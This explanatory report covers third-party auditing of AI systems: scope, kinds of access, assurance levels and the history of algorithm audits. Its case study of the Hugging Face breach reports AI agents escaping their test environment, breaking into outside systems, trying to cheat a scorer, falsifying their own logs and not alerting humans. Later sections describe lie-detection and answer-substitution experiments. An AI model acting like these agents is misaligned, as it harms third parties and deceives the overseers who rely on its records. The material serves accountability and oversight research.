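# Third-party audits of AI systems: what they cover, when they happen and what the law allows

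## What is a third-party audit of an AI system?

A third-party audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, by someone independent of both the developer and the user. Such systems include programs that rank job applicants, algorithms that select what people see on social media, and general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders usually cannot tell how these systems produce their outputs, and often have to rely on the company's own claims about how well they work. Other industries have long dealt with the same problem by having independent examiners check company accounts, food supply chains and consumer products, and people rely on the examiners' conclusions without seeing the confidential material behind them.

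The word "audit" is still used loosely in AI. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann note in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that people use "risk assessment", "conformity assessment", "compliance" and "auditing" almost interchangeably, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for what.

### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the object meets the audit criteria. The European Union Agency for Railways quotes this definition on its *Audit* page. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists what is required: three parties (the examiner, the party responsible for what is examined, and the intended users of the report), a definite subject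 matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

Suppose an auditor examines a program that screens job applications. The object of the audit is the version of the program that one employer ran in one year. A criterion might be that it passes women and men at similar rates. The evidence is the record of who applied and who got through, and the conclusion is a written statement of whether the program met the criterion. Someone, such as a regulator or a prospective customer, must also have a right to rely on that statement.

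Under the accountants' framework, an engagement counts only if the report has at least one intended user besides the responsible party. A board that wants a check on its own managers can be that user, but a report read only by the responsible managers does not meet the requirement.

AI audits are weakest in their criteria. A financial auditor works from accounting standards set before the engagement begins. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that, as of September 2026, no standard existed for a rigorous audit of the most capable AI models. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published audits of AI components working together in larger systems against three conditions: an independent auditor, systematic use of a standard, and attention to the risks of the whole system. The review only included audits that met the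 third condition. Most of the audits had no external auditor, and the use of standards was also deficient. The review concluded that the work looked more like evaluation than formal auditing.

A technology-oriented audit tests the AI system itself, while a process audit examines how the organisation designs, checks and runs it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" for the two together, partly because "audit" suggests a punitive inspection after something has gone wrong. In this report, an audit can take place before or after harm, and a company can volunteer for one.

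### What is not a third-party audit

Auditors conventionally distinguish between first, second and third parties, as Raji, Xu and colleagues explain in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). In a first-party audit, or internal review, a company examines its own product. Twitter did this after users complained in 2020 that its image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men. Its tests confirmed the complaint, according to *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Twitter published the result, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that outsiders rarely see the findings of internal audits. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier, as when a public agency tests software for bias before buying it.

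Capability evaluation measures what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises something, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit may use both, but it needs a claim or a standard to compare the results with. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release, and developers have fixed safety problems that the testers found. This testing becomes an audit when someone also states what result the model had to reach and reports whether it did.

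Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's Red-Teaming Network, which brings in outside researchers to support the company's own evaluations. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove much, since the next attacker may be better.

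Certification is a decision that follows an audit, so ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists certification audits as third-party audits, along with those that statutes or regulators require. Under the EU's AI Act, a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a member state, examines the technical documents and development procedures of certain high-risk systems, including some biometric systems. If the system passes, the developer can put the CE mark on it and sell it. Buyers can learn from the mark that the system passed, but not how narrowly it passed or what the examiner left out.

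### Three ways to become an auditor

The auditee (the company or public body under examination) may hire an outside auditor. It then chooses and pays the auditor, negotiates the questions and usually has a say in publication. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. HireVue, which sells hiring software, engaged the consultancy ORCAA in this way. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts of that audit as evidence of what can happen when the auditee controls the release of results.

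Such an auditor's independence is open to question. Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, call an outsider with a financial tie "external" and reserve "independent" for one without. Better conditions for the audit can reduce the problem. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed that evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer and should be free to publish anything except confidential information. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that keeping any right to redact meant the proposal had already failed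 on safety. He also expected auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to find criticism harder.

Other auditors work without the company's invitation. A university, newspaper or charity funds the work, the auditor chooses the question, and the company doesn't have to approve what is published. Raji and colleagues note that such work is not conventionally considered auditing in the strict sense, but they credit it with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm, which led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and the redesign or withdrawal of products. However, uninvited auditors can see only what any member of the public could see, and they may face legal threats for investigating too systematically. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes these audits as inherently oppositional, since the targets are likely to resist, especially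 if they are guilty.

The remaining route is a legal duty, where a statute, or a regulator acting under one, sets the main questions and determines how much the public learns. The auditee commonly still pays. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance and to publish the report with confidential passages removed. According to Cen and Alur, its independence rules include bans on the same organisation auditing a platform for more than ten years running or selling it other services in the year before or after an audit. A public agency can also do the work itself, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it reviews a medical AI tool before sale.

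Some arrangements give researchers both a legal claim to evidence and much of an academic's freedom to choose the question. Uninvited researchers have no such claim. For example, the Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" propose their own studies of the risks that large platforms create and obtain data for them through a regulator.

### Three kinds of access

Black-box access means the auditor can send inputs to a system and see the outputs, but nothing else. For example, an auditor of a hiring program could submit invented applications and record the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this much access. Black-box access provides evidence about the system itself rather than its description, allows tests of situations that have not yet arisen, and requires no knowledge of how the system works internally.

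With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the values the network computes as it processes an input), and can train the model further to look for dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues use the term grey-box access for the range between black-box and white-box access, where the auditor gets some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs.

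Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself: training data, source code, documentation, details of how customers use the system, and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues would add governance records and interviews with staff. Chiodo gives priority to the interviews, arguing that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask about them gets no more done than one with no documents.

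These kinds of access let an auditor answer different questions, so one can't replace another. An auditor who has all of a model's weights still can't check whether its developers had permission to use the training data. To see how the model treats a particular applicant, the auditor must be able to run it, however complete the paperwork is. Papers also define white-box access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes source code and the training procedure, whereas Casper and colleagues classify both as outside-the-box access. A report that claims "white-box access" should therefore list what the auditor saw.

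### From airline screens to frontier models

Complaints about self-serving algorithms go back at least to the airline industry of the 1970s and 1980s. American Airlines launched SABRE, a booking system it had developed with IBM, in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States could use it to book seats on most airlines. American's employees noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best one. According to Sandvig and colleagues, a group at the company then practised what it called "screen science", picking sorting rules that favoured American, until the top result was often an American flight that was longer and more expensive than its rivals. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the GAO, the congressional audit office, found that before 1984 the airline-owned systems displayed their owners' flights first. The two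 largest systems controlled about 70 per cent of domestically booked travel revenue.

Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, told Congress that the preferential display, with the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airlines' economic regulator, required each system to disclose on request the criteria it used to order flights and the weight of each. The rules also required an unbiased display. A federal appeals court upheld them the next year, and booking systems operated under such rules for two decades (Federal Register, 2004).

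The argument continued after disclosure, and by June 1986 Delta was accusing American of a new bias in how SABRE treated the elapsed time of a journey. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported Delta's calculation that diverting one $200 round trip a month on each of about 50,000 terminals would come to $120 million a year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection credits an audit with originally discovering the bias. That seems generous, since travel agents and competitors noticed something odd and antitrust investigators followed.

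The method that researchers now call an algorithm audit has a different origin. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a common later version, researchers send employers equally strong CVs with randomly assigned names, such as Emily or Lakisha, and compare the replies. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the technique to internet platforms. They saw one large difference from the housing studies, which estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords without drawing conclusions about any one of them. A study of web search would focus on a single company, Google, in a country where it has up to 98 per cent of the market.

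"Auditing Algorithms" (2014) described five designs for an audit. A researcher could read the platform's code, ask users what they had seen, send automated queries ("scraping"), operate fake accounts ("sock puppets"), or recruit people to use the platform as instructed. The paper presented recruiting people as the most promising design, partly because US computer-crime law seemed less likely to apply to it. It gave reading the code less support, because an algorithm's behaviour depends on the data that people feed into it. Reddit had published much of its ranking code, for example, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did.

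By then such studies had begun. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google ads were 25 per cent more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white ones. Teaching slides from Penn HCI place this result at the start of AI auditing. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and the Gender Shades study of facial recognition made this kind of audit famous. These auditors were outsiders who worked without an invitation.

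For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, the emphasis has moved towards auditors to whom the company grants access. At the start of 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits, and the voluntary external audits they knew of relied on black-box access and a little documentation. An early version of California's 2025 law on frontier models would have required yearly audits by an outside auditor, but the enacted text did not. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a fuller programme in which third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information would verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards.

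The Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party safety reviews. In September, California's governor signed laws that create a register of AI auditors and a framework for "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The promise is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

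### Three questions to ask of any audit

The value of an audit depends partly on what it covers, and is hard to judge from the date the auditor was hired. A careful test of one public model can miss the risks of a more dangerous one that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from a single component.

An audit's usefulness also depends on when it happens. An audit before release can prevent harm, but the auditors have to guess how people will use the system. After release, they can study real use, but some people may already have been harmed. In both cases the findings go out of date, and if the system is constantly revised, they may be misleading within days or weeks.

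An audit also depends on what right the auditor has to the evidence. Unless a contract or statute entitles the auditor to answers, the company can stop cooperating when the questions become awkward.

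## What does an audit examine, and who decides?

An audit's scope consists of the object audited, the version and period covered, the criteria, the risks considered, and the questions the auditor may ask. Whoever sets the scope can determine much of the result before testing starts. A company may set it in a contract, an uninvited auditor may choose it, or legislators may write it into a statute, as New York City's did for hiring tools.

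### The parts of a scope

An audit can examine a model, a full product, a chain of connected systems or an organisation. A product is a model plus everything the developer builds around it, such as standing instructions, filters, search tools and memory. In a chain, one system feeds another, as when a hospital passes a chatbot's summaries of patient records to a separate program that predicts risk. An audit of an organisation also covers how the company makes decisions, who can stop a release and how well it protects its computers.

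Auditors don't always get to examine what they want. When outside researchers audited the hiring platform Pymetrics, they covered only one product because they could not get the access needed to cover more. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* quotes them as saying that knowing "what we were not auditing" mattered as much as defining what they were auditing.

An auditor has to record a system's settings as well as the model's name to identify the version tested. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for sending users to one model or another can change the risk while the model stays the same. Even with the settings recorded, the model may treat the auditor differently from a customer. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a non-profit lab, that kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was told it was talking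 to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when told the user worked at an AI lab.

Criteria can come from the law, a published standard or the company's own promises. Promises are convenient to audit because the company has already put them in writing, but a company that promises little can pass easily. Laws have gaps too, which show up once the auditor lists the risks to include. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories for frontier developers:

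- intentional misuse, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as a system permanently deleting important files;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or help with self-harm.

The list was checked against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms. The list covered all of them except incidents that did little harm or did not involve frontier AI, such as those with self-driving cars. It deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

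Brundage and colleagues then compared the categories with existing rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers the first three and part of the last. California's and New York's laws on frontier models fully cover only information security and do not cover the social harms at all. An auditor who used only those state laws as criteria could pass a chatbot that left many users emotionally dependent on it.

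Two audits of the same model can also reach opposite verdicts, even if both have a reasonable scope. In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and an unreleased research model on hacking exercises. To measure the models' full abilities, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AI agents running on both models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

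One auditor might examine the public product, with its filters on, and ask whether they would stop an attack like this. The product might well pass. OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also considers it likely that the filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. Another auditor might examine the same model as OpenAI ran it internally and ask whether the company could keep it from attacking outsiders. OpenAI would fail that audit, because it could not. The first auditor's pass is useful to a customer deciding whether to buy the product, but it would not have helped Hugging Face.

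### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company from one part, and describe four ways it happens.

"Portfolio blindness" means the auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved system, although a frontier developer runs many others, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. "Configuration drift" means the settings have changed since the test, or the test never matched the real product. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help carry it out as one step in a long automated task. Finally, the auditor may check security at the wrong boundary. A well-defended public interface is little help if a thief can copy the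 weights from a poorly defended research server and run the model without safeguards. At least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen.

The Hugging Face breach, which happened six months later, closely fits the description of portfolio blindness. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. An audit confined to OpenAI's public products would not have examined that model.

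Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to study together a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it governs itself. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for its computing power may be training or running something the auditors don't know about. Interviews and decision records help auditors judge how far to trust the company's other documents.

Brundage and colleagues argue convincingly that audits should take the company as the unit of analysis, but nobody has yet worked out how to audit a whole company well. They call for research into a standard way of combining different kinds of evidence into one picture of a company's risk.

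### Four levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance to tell readers how thorough the examination was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the same purpose. The costs are loose estimates, and the last column gives Brundage and colleagues' view in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and cost | Feasibility |
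|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, through black-box access to several versions, with some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice, with logs, incident records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
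| AAL-3, high | All models and their internals, training data, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus checks on hardware and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 |

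The levels differ most in what the auditor can conclude. At AAL-1, a typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The system may still have that ability if bringing it out takes more skill or time than the auditor had. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and can catch a company that reported only its most flattering results. At AAL-3, the auditor could state that the company had disclosed every training run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms-control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with safety standards.

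They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Both recommendations are modest, since some professions would not accept an AAL-1 engagement as an audit, and neither level can rule out deliberate deception by the company. Ruling that out requires the higher levels, which were not yet feasible.

### Chains of connected systems

Most AI products now contain parts from several companies, and some faults appear only when those parts interact. Aviation has audited such interactions since the 1960s. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in countering its errors.

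To find AI audits that examine these connections, the reviewers screened 4,259 documents, gathered mostly in November 2024, and kept 58. They sorted the connections into three kinds, with examples from hospitals. The first is between components of a single system, where an error in transferring patient records could change a diagnosis. The second is between a system and its surroundings, so an auditor might ask how doctors use its recommendations when deciding whom to treat first. The third is between one AI system and another, such as a chatbot that summarises records for a risk predictor.

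Such audits can find things that a test of the model would miss. One studied how social workers kept or changed their risk scores after seeing an algorithm's. Another examined whether three British police forces had told the public about their trials of facial recognition. An audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca looked at how the company's dependence on outside suppliers for data and models limited what anyone could check.

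Almost two-thirds of the 58 documents only proposed a method or concept. Together, the documents named 33 qualities to assess, with an average of seven each. The most common was technical performance, which 69 per cent included. Few assessed the connections between a system's parts. About 10 per cent looked at compatibility (whether the connecting parts work together), 9 per cent at completeness (whether each part has everything it needs) and 7 per cent at oversight (whether someone clearly has authority to intervene). Some auditors described their audits as broader than their tests. One group claimed to audit *systems* for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only the accuracy of the *models*.

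The biggest gap is in auditing systems that involve more than one company. Under 30 per cent of the documents dealt with general-purpose or generative AI, where many firms' products may use one supplier's model. Those that did usually examined either the supplier's model or the customer's use of it, and rarely traced a fault from one to the other. Only about a quarter discussed involving outside vendors. Access is as much a problem as method, since a hospital can't inspect the inner workings of a model it rents. The review's search ended in 2024, so it may understate what auditors do today.

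### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working through ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but on 8 July they began leaving each other messages in an internal software store, and some soon reached the internet. By 13 July they had compromised parts of Hugging Face's live infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents were responsible.

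On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six in total. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) summarises the terms: three researchers, seven agreed questions, no queries to the main model involved, and a right for OpenAI to redact any non-public information. The investigators' own account confirms these terms and adds details that make them look better in some respects and worse in others.

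Seven questions were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the remaining question, whether the exercises themselves had encouraged the behaviour. It also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the evidence came from 7 July or later.

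*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repair plans. The investigators also could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

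The investigators couldn't use the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by OpenAI, and received more as they asked for them. They soon had about 285. To test whether these were enough, they took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, found that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and supplied a wider set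 that brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators could then find the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages.

The extra evidence changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the last visit that some agents had falsified their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained falsifications, all of which appeared to the investigators to be small tests. They would have missed these if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

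The investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. The exercises' creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of them were impossible to solve in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

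The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators failed to notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. The number of messages doesn't depend much on the model's honesty, but the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain because it relied on the model to spot deception and report it.

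OpenAI's redactions seem to have done less damage. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR also makes the unusual admission that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, the investigators worried that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but auditors who depend on companies to invite them back have an incentive to be lenient.

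The investigators could not conclude whether OpenAI should have prevented the breach, but OpenAI's own report describes several earlier warning signs. In May, agents began leaving each other notes in the software store, and by 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the store offline, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator-level control. After making repairs, OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day.

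Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. The June alert and the July outage both fell within the period under investigation, but none of the seven questions covered how the staff had responded. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to confirm it. By OpenAI's own account, outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings.

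No law required a wider inquiry. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach did not have to be reported under California's frontier AI law, which defines reportable incidents narrowly. The work was not strictly an audit, since the agreement set questions to answer but no standard for OpenAI to meet. It also doesn't fit the assurance levels well, because even AAL-1 assumes that the auditor can query the system.

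### Narrow or broad?

Starting with a narrow scope makes sense because it can give the public basic facts sooner. According to The Decoder, METR would want investigators in a full inquiry into the causes of such an incident to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what changed. This would take far longer than six days.

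Narrow audits are also cheaper and easier to compare. If two auditors apply the same test to the same version, a reader can compare the results directly. That quickly becomes impossible when everyone chooses their own qualities to examine, as the 33 in the review of connected systems show. Broad audits also need bigger teams. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without one can't be audited.

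A narrow scope is adequate only if the conclusions are equally narrow and someone else examines the rest. In the Hugging Face case, the agreement left out the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI, and no independent body has published answers to them. METR is careful to keep the conclusions in its report narrow, but someone who hears only that outsiders investigated the breach could easily assume they had examined the company's conduct.

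The power to change an audit's scope is therefore as important as how wide the scope is at the start. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen the inquiry in response to what they find. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields already do. METR did not have these powers. It could ask for more data, and OpenAI usually agreed, but the excluded questions remained outside the scope. OpenAI agreed from the outset that METR could publish the main terms of the engagement, so outsiders at least know what METR was not allowed to examine.

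## How much access, data and computing power does an auditor need?

What an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to find out. To compare how a hiring program treats women and men, an auditor mainly needs many job applications to test it with. To find out whether the developer is swapping the program's answers for better ones, the auditor may need to see inside the model. Most of the debate has been about access, but an auditor also needs enough data and the computing power to analyse it.

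### What each kind of access can show

The debate largely starts from Casper and colleagues' 2024 claim that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their main reason is that a modern AI system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try. An auditor can send a chatbot thousands of prompts and still miss an unusual phrase that switches off its safeguards. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The model's own explanations don't help much, because they often don't match how it reached its answers.

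Black-box access can be more or less extensive. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term even when the company lets the auditor switch off the filters, read the model's written reasoning, or query a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The helpful-only version is useful because refusals are hard to interpret. If a public chatbot won't explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the auditor can't tell whether the model is incapable of answering or its safeguards are preventing it.

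Grey-box access can reveal the probabilities a model assigns to words, which let an auditor estimate directly how often a dangerous answer would appear. An auditor who sees only the answers has to ask the same question many times to estimate this. The probabilities don't show why the model favours one answer over another.

White-box access lets the auditor calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. The auditor can use them to search for an input that makes the model fail, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using openly available models, and then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. An auditor with white-box access can also test a language model by training it further, since a small number of harmful examples can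 almost entirely undo its safety training.

Casper and colleagues use flattery to show how white-box evidence differs from black-box evidence. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect examples and look for a pattern, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal activations reveal which kind of user it is talking to. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't flatter users in this way. However, methods for reading activations are still unreliable.

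Outside-the-box access can reveal faults in the training data. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has already run can also concentrate on what those tests didn't cover.

Cen and Alur ask which kind of access an auditor needs most. They consider the training data, the training procedure, the "skeleton" of the model (its design without the weights) and the finished model. Developers can train very different models from the same data or the same design, so only the finished model provides firm evidence of how the system behaves.

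*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* illustrates this with Facebook. Around 2017, part of the News Feed algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights could have asked Facebook to justify them, but would have had to test the running system to measure their effect.

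Cen and Alur therefore make black-box access the minimum. It lets an auditor reuse a test after the developer rebuilds the system, provided the inputs and outputs keep the same form. But they don't think it is always enough, since it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Their position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly on how much more access to ask for. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, partly because nobody can tailor a large-scale auditing scheme to every system.

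To decide how much more an auditor needs, Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a statistical test. The test starts from a presumption, which stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. If the law presumes that a system complies, the auditor has to find evidence that it doesn't, and a company may gain by sharing little. If the law presumes that the system doesn't comply, the company needs evidence to clear itself. The rule-maker also has to choose how often the test may wrongly find a compliant system non-compliant. The auditor needs more evidence if the rule-maker allows fewer of these mistakes.

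### Measuring the trade-offs

In November 2026 Goyal, Cen and colleagues tried to measure how much each resource helps an auditor. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it got and, as a proxy for computing power, how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the score or probabilities behind the answer, then the internal layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

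The results are presented as level curves, which work like contour lines on a map. With access on one axis and the number of queries on the other, each curve connects the combinations that give equally accurate audits. If a curve runs from low access and many queries to high access and few queries, the auditor can replace one resource with the other. If it runs parallel to the queries axis, extra queries don't improve the audit.

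The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. Each took five inputs, including the person's group. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. The probe estimated the gap from between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's responses to them.

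For the second task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer. When the auditor sent a query, the developer secretly ran a different input and reported that response instead. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar input that gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with downloadable weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. In a typical example, a user asked whether Bishkek is a city, and Llama, under hidden instructions to deceive, replied that it is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions, and its training set contained 100 to 3,000 transcripts.

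The table shows how much each resource helped. For the fairness gap, it gives the average error, where 0.10 means ten percentage points. For the other tasks, it gives the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access | More queries or transcripts | Larger probe |
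|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with probes of at least 10,000 parameters | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detecting substituted answers | AUROC rises by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
| Detecting lies | First internal layer adds 0.13; each later layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

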